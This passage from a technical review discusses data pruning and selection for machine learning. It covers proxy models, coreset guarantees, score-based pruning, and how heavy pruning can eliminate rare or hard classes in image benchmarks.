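Sorscher and colleagues also analysed pruning when the examples are scored by an imperfect probe, a classifier whose boundary is tilted away from the true one. With a tilt of 10 degrees, the probe mislabels about 6% of examples, and keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. With a tilt of 20 degrees, it mislabels about 11%, and the limit is 46%. At least in this model, a filter that keeps a tenth of its pool would therefore need a very accurate probe.

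However, a more accurate proxy does not always select better data. Kolossov and colleagues tested this on KITTI-360, a dataset of images recorded from a moving car. The task was to tell whether an image contained a car. They trained a strong surrogate on 14,720 labelled images and a weak one on 1,472, then used each to select from a separate pool of 34,345. The target model was a logistic regression on 2,048 features that a pretrained network had extracted from each image.

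Favouring images that the surrogate was unsure about gave a lower test error than training on the whole pool, as long as the selection kept at least about 40% of the images. The gain was largest without weights. It did not come from extra labels, since 60% of the pool plus the weak surrogate's own training images comes to only about 22,000 images. The strength of the surrogate made almost no difference, but when the experimenters cut the pool to 3,434 images, the weak surrogate selected better data than the strong one.

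Their theory partly explains this. A developer who trusts the proxy's confidence will keep too few of the items that the proxy is wrongly sure about. If the proxy could be wrong by some margin, the safest rule is to assume the labels are as uncertain as that margin allows.

Suppose the proxy gives one kind of item a 1% chance of a positive label and another kind a 40% chance, and the developer cares equally about both. If these estimates are exact, the best choice is to take a fifth as many samples of the first kind as of the second. If each estimate could be 5 points too low, the safest choice is to take almost half as many.

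The image test is weaker evidence about language models than it may appear, because both surrogates were logistic regressions on the same features as the target model. The weak surrogate was trained on less data but could represent everything the strong one could. A small language model, by contrast, may be unable to recognise some kinds of text at all.

### Coresets and what they guarantee

A separate line of research in computer science uses weights to make a small sample represent a whole dataset. A coreset is a weighted subset on which every candidate solution has the same total loss as on the full data, to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Researchers usually build coresets by importance sampling, which selects data points with unequal probabilities and weights each one by the inverse of its probability.

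The chance depends on an item's sensitivity, the largest share of the total cost that the item accounts for under any candidate solution. For item p and solution q,

s(p) = max over q of cost(p, q) / Σ cost(p′, q),

where the sum runs over all items p′. When the cost is the square of a linear prediction, sensitivity is the same as leverage. Let T be the sum of all sensitivities. The algorithm draws m items, choosing item p with probability s(p)/T each time, and gives it the weight T/(m·s(p)). As *Fault Tolerant Coresets* (2026) shows, no single draw can then contribute more than T/m of the full dataset's cost, so large weights cannot let a few items dominate. *New Frameworks for Offline and Streaming Coreset Constructions* (2016) proves that a sample size proportional to

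(T/ε²) · (d log T + log(1/δ))

is enough, where d measures the complexity of the set of solutions and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

This scheme tends to select unusual items. Suppose a thousand points form a tight cluster and one point lies far away. Almost all the cost of a solution that fits only the cluster comes from the lone point, so that point has a sensitivity close to 1 and the sample will almost certainly include it. For k-means, a method that groups points around k centres, *Approximation Preserving Coresets* (2026) proves that the sample very probably preserves the total weight and cost of every cluster in a near-optimal grouping. A perplexity threshold, by contrast, tends to remove unusual text.

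A coreset's guarantee covers only the total cost, for the solutions and cost function that the designer specified. A group of items that makes up 0.1% of the cost under every solution could be missing from the coreset without violating a 5% guarantee. A coreset also reproduces the pool's faults. Kolossov and colleagues point out that leverage sampling began as a way to approximate the full-data fit, rather than to reduce error on new data.

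*Scalable Learning of Multivariate Distributions via Coresets* (2026) lists linear, logistic, probit and Poisson regression among the models for which researchers have built coresets this way. This is much harder for large neural networks. If a network were flexible enough to fail on any one example while fitting all the others, every example would have a sensitivity near 1, and the guarantee would require keeping almost all the data.

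### The limits of score-based pruning

Filters that threshold a score offer no such guarantee. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, study what happens as the pool grows without limit. The retained data approach the pool's distribution inside the accepted region, and the learner never trains on anything outside that region, however much data the developer collects.

Ayed and Hayou call a pruning method valid if the resulting model approaches the best achievable one as the pool grows. Random pruning is valid, but they prove that, for binary classification, pruning by a score that depends on the labels is not valid when the model is flexible enough and the retained fraction small enough. They also prove that every score of this type, with or without labels, fails on some data distribution, which they construct by concentrating most of the data where the score is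 unfavourable.

One of their simulations used a score that keeps the examples with the largest prediction errors. If 95% of items of some kind have the label 1, a strict filter based on this score keeps only the other 5%, and a model trained on them learns that such items always have the label 0. In the simulation, keeping 20% of the data reversed the usual labels in two regions in this way. Scores that ignore the labels avoid this fault, but they still leave the model unconstrained wherever they remove all the data.

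In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three score-based methods generally did worse than random pruning when they kept less than 30% of the images. Kolossov and colleagues found that, also below about 30%, a mild preference for uncertain images began to work much better than keeping only the most uncertain ones.

Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to spend 90% of the budget on the best-scoring items and 10% on random draws from the rest, with the draws weighted to represent everything the score left out. If the filter keeps 20% of the pool, each randomly drawn item needs a weight of 41. This correction removes the lasting error, so any score is valid, but it cannot make a poor score informative. In the simulation, the corrected method needed a half to a third as much data as random pruning when it kept a moderate share of the pool. Random pruning was still better when both kept only 10%.

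### Imperfect judges and changed targets

More recent theory allows for errors in both the labels and the judge that selects examples. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives an exact formula for the test error of a linear classifier, given the accuracy of the labels, the accuracy of the judge and how closely the two agree. If data are plentiful and the judge is nearly perfect, the best strategy is to keep hard examples when the labels are accurate and easy ones when they are not. In simulations that compared keeping hard examples with random selection, keeping all the data was best in three of four cases, and pruning helped only when data were plentiful and the labels accurate. The theorem on the best strategy does not cover a poor judge, which is the usual worry with a small proxy.

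Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, ask whether selection produces a better final model or only reaches the same one with less data. If the pool already matches the test distribution, no selection can achieve a lower test loss than training on an unlimited amount of the pool. The gains that Kolossov and colleagues prove are compatible with this, because they affect a part of the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Such gains can still save a lot of computing time.

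Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical web pages. When the target was more pages of the same kind, five selection methods that kept 60% of the data produced average scores of 14.3 to 17.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 17.2 for the full pool. When the target was a collection of mathematics questions with answers, two methods that compared the data with the target produced averages of 27.1 and 31.3. Selection was therefore very useful for moving the model towards a chosen target. Abilities outside the target and the benchmarks could have declined without affecting these scores.

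### Average error and rare behaviour

Most of these theorems measure success by average error on a fixed test distribution, and an average can improve while a rare behaviour disappears. Suppose a behaviour makes up 0.1% of test cases, and a model trained on the full pool gets 20% of those cases wrong and 10% of all others, for an average error of 10.01%. If a filter removes every example of the behaviour, and the new model gets all of those cases wrong but only 9.5% of the others, the average error falls to 9.59%. Any improvement of more than about 0.08 percentage points on the common cases would have lowered the average despite the loss.

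Such losses may be more likely in practice than in the theory, which uses simple models. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so data from the ends determine the predictions in the middle, and a developer can safely discard the middle data. A language model applies some of what it learns in one subject to others, but examples of standard English will not teach it the vocabulary of a dialect.

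Kolossov and colleagues include one example without any sharing, where the model has to learn the label frequency for each kind of item separately. The squared error is then proportional to

Σ q·u / (π·p),

where the sum runs over kinds, p is a kind's share of the pool, q is its importance in the test, u is the variance of its labels and π is its retention probability. As π approaches zero for any kind that matters, the formula grows without limit. If importance equals share, the best π is proportional to √(u/p). Of two kinds with equally variable labels, one that is 100 times rarer should have a retention rate 10 times as high. A filter that keeps rare kinds at a lower rate than common ones would then be making a mistake even by the standard of average error.

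Published results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, may show the same tension between average and rare cases. Dohmatob and colleagues compare scores from several earlier studies in which developers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on worked solutions. On the full 2024 competition, the model scored 56.7% after training on a curated set of 1,000 solutions and 53.3% after training on the pool of 59,000 from which that set came. On the hardest questions, it scored 28.4% with 1,000 solutions, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. However, the sets of 1,000 in the two comparisons came from different sources, and a set of 114,000 led to a lower score on the hardest questions than the set of 10,000, so these results do not establish that curation itself harmed performance on hard questions.

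## Whether weak and strong models agree on data

In Kolossov and colleagues' image test, the weak surrogate shared its features with the target model. A small language model may lack this advantage, so other researchers have checked whether small and large models rank data in the same order, and whether a large model learns as much from data a small model selects as from data it selects itself.

### Agreement on individual items

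In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) used small neural networks to select training data for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the larger network was ResNet164, a 164-layer image classifier that took four hours to train. The smaller one, ResNet20, took 26 minutes and had an error rate of 7.6%, which was 2.5 percentage points higher than ResNet164's. The researchers counted how many times during training ResNet20 misclassified each image after previously classifying it correctly, then kept the half of the images with the highest counts. ResNet164 was about as accurate when trained on that half as when trained on all the images.

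Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. By this measure, networks of different depths agreed about as closely as two training runs of the same network did. Repeated runs differ only by chance, so nobody could expect a proxy to do much better.

Results were weaker elsewhere. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, every selection that removed a significant share of the data raised the target's error. On Amazon reviews rated from one to five stars, selection did no better than choosing reviews at random. Selecting with the target's own scores had the same problem on both datasets, so it came from the scoring method rather than the proxy.

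Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, studied instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. They scored each pair by its instruction-following difficulty:

IFD(y | x) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y),

where PPL(y | x) is a model's perplexity on the response y given the instruction x, and PPL(y) is its perplexity on the response alone. If the instruction cuts the perplexity from 12 to 6, the score is 0.5. A score just below 1 means that the instruction hardly helps, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign of difficulty. They discard pairs that score 1 or more and keep the highest-scoring pairs among the rest.

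The main target was LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the smallest proxy was GPT-2, which has 124 million. The study compared the proxies' scores with the target's on three instruction datasets.

| Dataset | Proxy model | Rank correlation with target | Overlap in selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.68 | 28% |
| Alpaca | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.80 | 38% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.79 | 24% |
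| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.82 | 18% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.88 | 33% |
| WizardLM | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.80 | 42% |
| WizardLM | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.89 | 52% |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 5% of their selections, so the overlaps are well above chance. But in every row except the last, most of the proxy's selections differ from the target's. The correlation also predicts the overlap poorly. On Alpaca-GPT4, GPT-2-XL had a higher correlation than the much smaller GPT-2 but a lower overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.82 would imply an overlap of about half in the top 5%. The cut-off at 1 may explain part of the shortfall, because a pair that scores just below 1 with one model, near the top of its list, may score just above 1 with the other and be excluded.

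Li and colleagues then trained LLaMA2-7B on 5% of Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. To get a winning score, they subtracted losses from wins, divided by the number of comparisons, and added 1. The score was 1.13 when GPT-2 had selected the data, 1.30 when LLaMA2-7B had selected its own, and 0.94 for a random 5%. GPT-2's selection was therefore better than random but worse than LLaMA2-7B's, though scoring the data took 8 minutes instead of 161. With GPT-2's selection, the average over four benchmarks rose slightly, from 55.3 to 55.7, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 47.0 to 45.2.

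### Agreement on whole datasets

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained two models on each of ten datasets, a large one with 760 million parameters and a proxy with 57 million that used 175 times less computation. The datasets included Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers and four selections aimed at SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. They measured how closely the large models' losses followed the proxies' losses using R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

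R² was 0.99 on C4, a collection of web text, and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. It was 0.89 on the Pile, a mixture of text from many sources, and only 0.65 on SQuAD. A still smaller proxy, with 370 times less computation than the large model, also did poorly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Small proxies did no better than guessing on HellaSwag, yet their losses tracked the large model's, so a proxy did not need to be good at a task to be informative about it. Agreement on individual test questions was high for most of HellaSwag and much lower for SQuAD.

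The ten datasets were very different, which makes a high R² easier to get. A developer usually compares more similar options, such as two thresholds for the same filter. If R² is 0.97 over a wide range of datasets and the developer's options span only a fifth of that range, R² among those options would be about 0.56, assuming the same scatter around the line.

Wang and colleagues tested closer alternatives in their study of small training runs. Their 23 data recipes were ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, three published web corpora, four variants of one corpus with different limits on repetition, and six blends of text that was easier or harder for a simple model trained on Wikipedia to predict. The models came from three families and had 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Engineers normally tune training settings to suit the dataset they choose, so the researchers tuned each target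 model separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

With ordinary learning rates, the recipe rankings from three small proxies of different families had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from tuned GPT2-Large models. The correlation was near zero or negative in many subject areas. A team that tried only the proxy's top few recipes at full scale could get a validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) more than 0.25 above the best recipe's.

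Wang and colleagues explain these errors by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ the gradient of the training loss and ∇ℓ_val the gradient of the validation loss, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ.

The first-order term measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient, as in the influence scores described earlier. The matrix H in the second-order term describes how the validation loss curves. When the loss curves upwards, a long step loses part of the expected gain or overshoots the minimum. The second-order term grows with η², so it matters mainly at high learning rates.

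Suppose that ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ is 1 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and that ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ is 6 for A and 2 for B. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the validation loss by 0.0097 and a step on B lowers it by 0.0079, so A looks better. With a learning rate of 0.15, the reductions are 0.0825 for A and 0.0975 for B, so B looks better. The ranking flips at a learning rate of 0.1.

The remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The proxies then learn less, but the first-order term dominates the comparison. With rates below 0.0001, all three proxies reached rank correlations above 0.92. At 0.00001, a GPT-2 proxy with 125 million parameters had a correlation above 0.95 with tuned Pythia models with 1 billion. The 23 recipes form 253 pairs. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.75 puts about 56 of those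 pairs in the wrong order, and a proxy with 0.95 about 24.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for random-feature models, networks in which only the last layer is trained. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets very probably rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide network. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, and the experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters and a single pass through the data. The method also gives higher scores to recipes whose gradients resemble those of the validation set, so kinds of text missing from that set may add little to a recipe's score.

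### Training on a small model's selection

Even if the rankings agree only partly, the small model's selection may still be useful. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) estimated how much each candidate text would raise or lower a model's loss on chosen tasks if it were in the training set. It added up these effects to predict the loss for any selection, and kept the texts estimated to lower the loss most. The sum ignores redundancy between texts because it treats each text's effect as the same whatever else is in the training set.

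Models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on data selected from C4 for three tasks together, performed as well on other benchmarks as models trained on random data with twice the computation. Two standard methods that choose text resembling the target tasks did no better than random selection. In separate tests on single tasks, some of the most useful texts looked like nonsense, so a person or model judging quality would probably have rejected them.

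In a related experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used DSDM to select data for their 760-million-parameter model and varied the size of the proxy. Every proxy beat random selection, but the benefit began to fall once the proxy's training computation dropped to a quarter of the target's. When they compared whole datasets, proxies had worked well on most tests with 1/175 of the target's computation. In these experiments, selecting individual texts required a much larger proxy than ranking very different datasets.

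*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used two models with 150 million parameters each. The first was trained on general text, and the second was a copy of the first trained further on examples of the target text. The method scores each candidate by subtracting its loss under the first model from its loss under the second, and keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on the selected data matched the loss on books of one trained on 25 times as much random data, and the average accuracy on eight question-answering tasks of one trained on 11 times as much.

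The savings in computation were smaller, because the two small models had to score 64 texts for each one kept. By the researchers' formula, that scoring takes almost eight times as much computation as training the large model on the texts kept. The overall saving is about two thirds for books and a fifth for the question-answering tasks, not counting the computation used to train the small models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also note that scoring each text separately does not encourage variety.

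In *BLISS*, Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the proxy close to the target during selection by penalising the proxy when its next-token predictions differed from the target's. Data they selected while training a 1-billion-parameter model also worked for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1.4% higher than with an earlier influence-based method. This is evidence that selections can transfer to a larger model, but it does not show what the larger model would have selected.

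### Why a more accurate model can be a worse filter

If filtering depended mainly on general ability, developers could use the strongest model they can afford. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does, using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A CLIP filter scores how well a web image fits the text beside it and drops poor matches. The researchers filtered the same pool of data with different CLIP models, trained a new model on each filtered dataset, and measured the new models' accuracy on ImageNet.

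A filter's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected. One filter selected data as well as OpenAI's CLIP models did, even though its own accuracy was 30% lower. The filter's size also had little effect, but the quality of its training data mattered a lot. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million carefully chosen image-caption pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered web pairs. The filter's own accuracy declined steadily, but the value of its selections fell sharply as soon as a small share of the pairs was unfiltered, leaving them only slightly better than no filtering.

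One possible cause is the way CLIP models learn, though Fang and colleagues do not establish this. Training raises the similarity score of every image-text pair in the data. If some pairs are mismatched, the model learns to give high scores to the kind of pair a filter should reject. It may still classify photographs well, because classification only requires the right label to score higher than the others.

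The more recent *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) found that, among checkpoints from one training run, the more accurate ones were also better filters. It also reports that a smaller, less accurate CLIP model selected data as good as that chosen by a larger one from OpenAI. The two studies are compatible if accuracy is a useful guide to filtering ability only among filters with similar training data. Both concern captioned images, so a text classifier may behave differently.

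### Proxy mismatch in fine-tuning

Developers often assume that a smaller language model is a good proxy for a larger one from the same family. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on four target models in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*. They used gradients to estimate the influence of each example in Dolly, a set of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned the target on the 5% with the highest estimates. The table shows how many points each target lost when they estimated influence with a smaller model from its family instead of the target itself. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and TyDiQA is a set of questions in many languages.

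| Target model | Smaller proxy | Drop on MMLU | Drop on BBH | Drop on TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 1B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5B | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The proxies look nearly perfect on MMLU and much worse on the multilingual questions in TyDiQA. The small drops on MMLU are weak evidence of agreement, because Chen and colleagues found that data from Dolly could do little to improve that score. The TyDiQA estimates may be noisy because they rested on only nine sample questions, but the score drops for all four targets.

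Chen and colleagues also examined proxies made by compressing the target. In a small test network, mild compression left the loss almost unchanged but quickly scrambled the ranking of training examples by influence. Two models can therefore predict about equally well but give different estimates of which data would help. Their compression method keeps the parts of the network that matter most for influence, then trains the result to match the target's gradients and outputs. A 1.5-billion-parameter proxy made this way from Qwen3-4B selected slightly better data than the ready-made 1.7-billion-parameter model, with average scores of 64.2 versus 63.8.

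For Gemma3-4B, all three compressed proxies selected better data on average than the target did. The target's ranking is only an estimate, so a proxy that disagrees with it is not always wrong. Similarly, in image classification, Khaddaj and colleagues found that a large network's influence estimates correlated at only about 0.21 with its actual losses after training on different subsets. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19.

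A proxy can also be a poor match when it is the same size as the target. In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They updated the model for one step on a batch of examples and recorded how much the loss on each example fell. They then trained a small scoring model to predict which examples would show larger falls, and selected data by combining its scores with quality ratings and a measure of variety.

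Sun and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a copy of the model that had already trained on a random 5% of the data. They measured performance as a percentage of that achieved by training on the full dataset. When they kept 5% of the data, performance fell from 100.8% with the original model to 93.2% with the copy, almost the same as the 93.0% for random selection. When they kept 15%, it fell only from 102.7% to 101.7%. Chen and colleagues used this kind of preliminary training on 5% of the data for all their target models, so it may have changed those models' rankings of the data too.

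The original model's preferences were not enough on their own. When Sun and colleagues kept 10% of the data, selecting by those preferences alone scored 92.3, while random selection scored 95.3. They suggest that selecting this way concentrated on a narrow range of easy examples. Selecting by quality and variety scored 100.2 without any model's preferences and 97.8 with the mismatched copy's preferences added. Small differences in these results may be noise, since random selection scored lower with 15% of the data than with 10%.

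### What a high correlation leaves open

Two models can agree closely on a score that is useless for selecting data, because agreement shows only that they rank the data similarly. On Alpaca, the rank correlation between GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B was 0.73 for perplexity and 0.68 for instruction difficulty. But when Li and colleagues used GPT-2's perplexity to choose 5% of the data, the winning score was 0.26, compared with 0.94 for random selection.

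Shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the text's true value, an error common to both models, and an error of its own. If these are all independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.2, the two models' scores correlate at 2/2.2, or 0.91, but each score correlates with true value at only 1/√2.2, or 0.67. Two models that have seen little of a dialect could easily share an error about it. A quality classifier trained on a strong model's labels may also inherit that model's errors, and high agreement with those labels would not reveal them.

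An average over all items can also hide a complete reversal on a rare class. Suppose a large model ranks 1% of a pool above everything else and a small model ranks the same 1% below everything else, while the two models order the other 99% identically. Their rank correlation is still 0.94. If each model keeps its top 10%, their selections overlap by 90%, but the rare class makes up a tenth of the large model's selection and none of the small model's.

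Calculating the correlation within each class does not help in this example if both models rank the items in the class in the same order. An analyst would need to compare how much of the class each model keeps, which requires knowing which class to check. Comparing scores cannot detect an error that both models share. To find such an error, developers would have to train a model on some of the text that both models rejected.

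## Image-classification tests of data pruning

Researchers can easily see when pruning eliminates a class from an image-classification dataset because every image has a class label, whereas web text has no agreed list of classes. CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 classes with 500 training images each. Researchers can count the images of each class that remain after pruning to get that class's retention probability, then measure the trained network's accuracy on test images of the same class.

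Data pruning removes training examples, whereas network pruning removes weights from a model. Network pruning can also harm some classes more than others, as Paganini (2020) documented in *Prune Responsibly* with over 100,000 image classifiers. That harm comes from shrinking the model, so it is not evidence about the effects of data selection.

In most of the experiments below, the network that scores the images has the same architecture as the network that trains on the selected ones. The results therefore show the effects of selection without the added problem of a weak proxy.

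### The scores

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced the forgetting count that Coleman and colleagues used with their small proxy. It is the number of times a network gets an image wrong after getting it right, and images that the network never learns rank highest. About 31% of the images in CIFAR-10 were learned and never forgotten in any of five training runs, and pruning removes such images first. High counts can also indicate bad data. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, the mislabelled images were forgotten most.

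Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) introduced two more scores in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. GraNd is the expected size of the gradient that an image produces:

GraNd(x, y) = E‖∇L(x, y)‖.

An image with a small gradient can have only a small effect, in one training step, on the loss for any other image. EL2N is a cheaper approximation that uses only the network's output:

EL2N(x, y) = E‖p − y‖,

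where p lists the predicted probability of each class and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an EL2N score of 0.37, and a prediction of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) has a score of 1.16. Both methods average scores over several networks and keep the images with the highest averages.

Paul and colleagues discarded half of CIFAR-10 using EL2N scores without losing accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they pruned much more. They suggested that keeping only the images with the largest errors might exclude an entire subpopulation.

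Dynamic Uncertainty, from *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), measures how much the predicted probability of an image's correct class varies during training. The method calculates the standard deviation of this probability over every window of ten successive epochs (passes through the data), averages the results, and keeps the images with the highest scores. An image scores close to zero if its probability stays near 0.95 or stays near 0.05. He and colleagues wanted to remove redundant and mislabelled images, but correctly labelled images that the network fails to learn also score low. A network trained on the 75% of ImageNet that the method kept had an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 79.6% for all the data and 77.8% for a random 75%.

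The last method, a greedy coreset, selects images one at a time so that every image in the pool ends up close to a selected one, measuring distance between the network's internal representations of them. It ignores labels and, unlike the coresets described earlier, does not weight the selected images to preserve the total loss.

### Which classes disappear

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) compared all five methods with random pruning. They trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet). They kept between 10% and 90% of the data and ran each experiment three times.

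Worst-class accuracy is the network's test accuracy on the class it classifies least accurately. The study also reports the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracies, and the standard deviation of accuracy across classes. Even without pruning, VGG-19 had an average accuracy of 70.0% on CIFAR-100 but only 35.8% on its worst class, although every class had the same number of training images.

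Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on worst-class accuracy and the other measures of robustness. When it pruned CIFAR-100 to 10% of its images, which is enough for 50 per class, it left some classes with none. If this reduced accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to zero and changed nothing else, average accuracy over the 100 classes would fall by only 0.36 percentage points.

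When little data remained, Dynamic Uncertainty removed the largest shares from the classes that were hardest for a network trained on all the data. The other methods tended to remove more from the easy classes, and forgetting counts did so most strongly. When little data remained, forgetting counts also left the classes closer to equal in size than EL2N or GraNd did.

Favouring hard classes did not reliably protect accuracy on them. Pruning TinyImageNet to 30% of its examples with either GraNd or forgetting counts gave a worst-class accuracy of 1.0%, compared with 8.7% for random pruning and 17.8% for the full dataset.

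### Two classes on a line

Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with an example in which each item is a single number. Class A has a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Class B has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is more spread out and harder to classify. The classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns everything above it to B. The error rates are

A: Φ((−1 − t)/0.5)  and  B: Φ(t − 1),

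where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

With equal numbers of A and B, the average error is lowest at t = −0.17, where the two density curves cross. Moving the threshold in either direction would add more errors in one class than it removed in the other. At t = −0.17, the error is 4.8% for A and 12.1% for B.

The worst-class error is lowest when the two errors are equal, which happens when t is the same number of standard deviations from both means. This gives t = −1/3, which is 1.33 standard deviations from each mean. The error is then 9.1% for both classes, and the average error rises from 8.5% to 9.1%.

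Ordinary training produces this threshold if the classes are in the right proportion. At a given number of standard deviations from the mean, the height of a normal curve is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. A's curve is therefore twice as high as B's at t = −1/3, and the curves weighted by class size cross there if B has twice as many examples. In general, each class's share of the data should be proportional to its standard deviation. A developer who starts with equal classes and wants to keep half the data should keep a random third of A and a random two thirds of B.

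Pruning by score can produce close to the ideal shares without moving the threshold. Vysogorets and colleagues adapted a method from Sorscher and colleagues that treats items near their class mean as easy and removes them. In this example, removing everything within 0.46 of either mean discards half the data and keeps 36% of A and 64% of B. But the discarded items of A lie between −1.46 and −0.54, and those of B between 0.54 and 1.46. Any threshold between −0.54 and 0.54 classifies all of them correctly, so removing them does not change the number of errors that threshold makes. The best threshold therefore remains −0.17, and B's error remains 12.1%.

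If the developer instead draws the same 36% and 64% at random, the threshold moves to about −0.31 and the errors become 8.3% and 9.5%. Random pruning lowers each class's density curve without changing its shape, so the curves cross at a new point. This is selection on observables: retention depends only on the label, so the retained items still represent their class, including near the boundary.

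### Quotas by class error

Real images have no single standard deviation to measure, so Vysogorets and colleagues use error rates instead. Their method, DRoP, first trains a network on all the data and measures rₖ for each class on validation images. To keep a fraction d of the data, it keeps a fraction

dₖ = d(1 − rₖ)/Z

of class k, chosen at random, where Z is the average error across the dataset. Suppose two equally large classes have errors of 10% and 40%, and the developer wants to keep half the data. Then Z is 25%, and the quotas are 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. If a quota exceeds 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and gives the surplus to the others.

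Error rates are only a rough substitute for standard deviations. In the example with two normal distributions, the quotas for keeping half the data would be 29% of A and 71% of B. These quotas overcorrect, giving errors of about 11.1% for A and 8.2% for B, though the worst-class error is still lower than the original 12.1%.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, with the average first and the worst class second. With no pruning, the figures were 70.0% and 35.8%.

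| Method | 80% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
| Forgetting | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| GraNd with DRoP quotas | 68.7 / 36.3 | 55.9 / 30.1 | 35.5 / 15.0 |
| Random with DRoP quotas | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |

Random pruning with DRoP quotas raised worst-class accuracy by almost ten points while discarding half the data, but average accuracy fell by six points. The same quotas helped GraNd only slightly, and only when 30% of the data remained. As in the two-class example, the right class shares were not enough when a score chose the images within each class. Random pruning often did better than GraNd or forgetting counts when it used the class shares those methods produced.

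The gain in worst-class accuracy is reported to more decimal places than the test set supports. Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half the test images for validation, which left about 50 per class in CIFAR-100, so ten percentage points represent about five images. But the quotas also improved worst-class accuracy on the other datasets when half the training data remained.

The researchers also tried correcting for hard classes by weighting each class in the training loss by its current error rate, using all the data. This raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.7 points, less than the quotas did with half as many images. When they used a network trained this way to compute EL2N scores, the selected data produced some of the most uneven results in the study, possibly because such a network makes smaller errors on hard classes, so EL2N keeps fewer of their images.

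### Light pruning and weak classes

Light pruning, by contrast, may improve accuracy on the classes where a network does worst. Vysogorets and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* by Pote, Adnan and colleagues (2023), which used EL2N to remove 10 to 20% of the data. The network's accuracy on those classes was higher than with the full dataset.

This is compatible with the failures under heavy pruning. EL2N removes mostly easy images first, and easy classes contain more of them. Light pruning can therefore increase the weak classes' share of the data while keeping most of the variety within each class. Heavy pruning leaves only the hardest images, some of which are mislabelled. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) also warns that scores favouring hard examples can reduce coverage and select too many outliers when pruning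 is severe.

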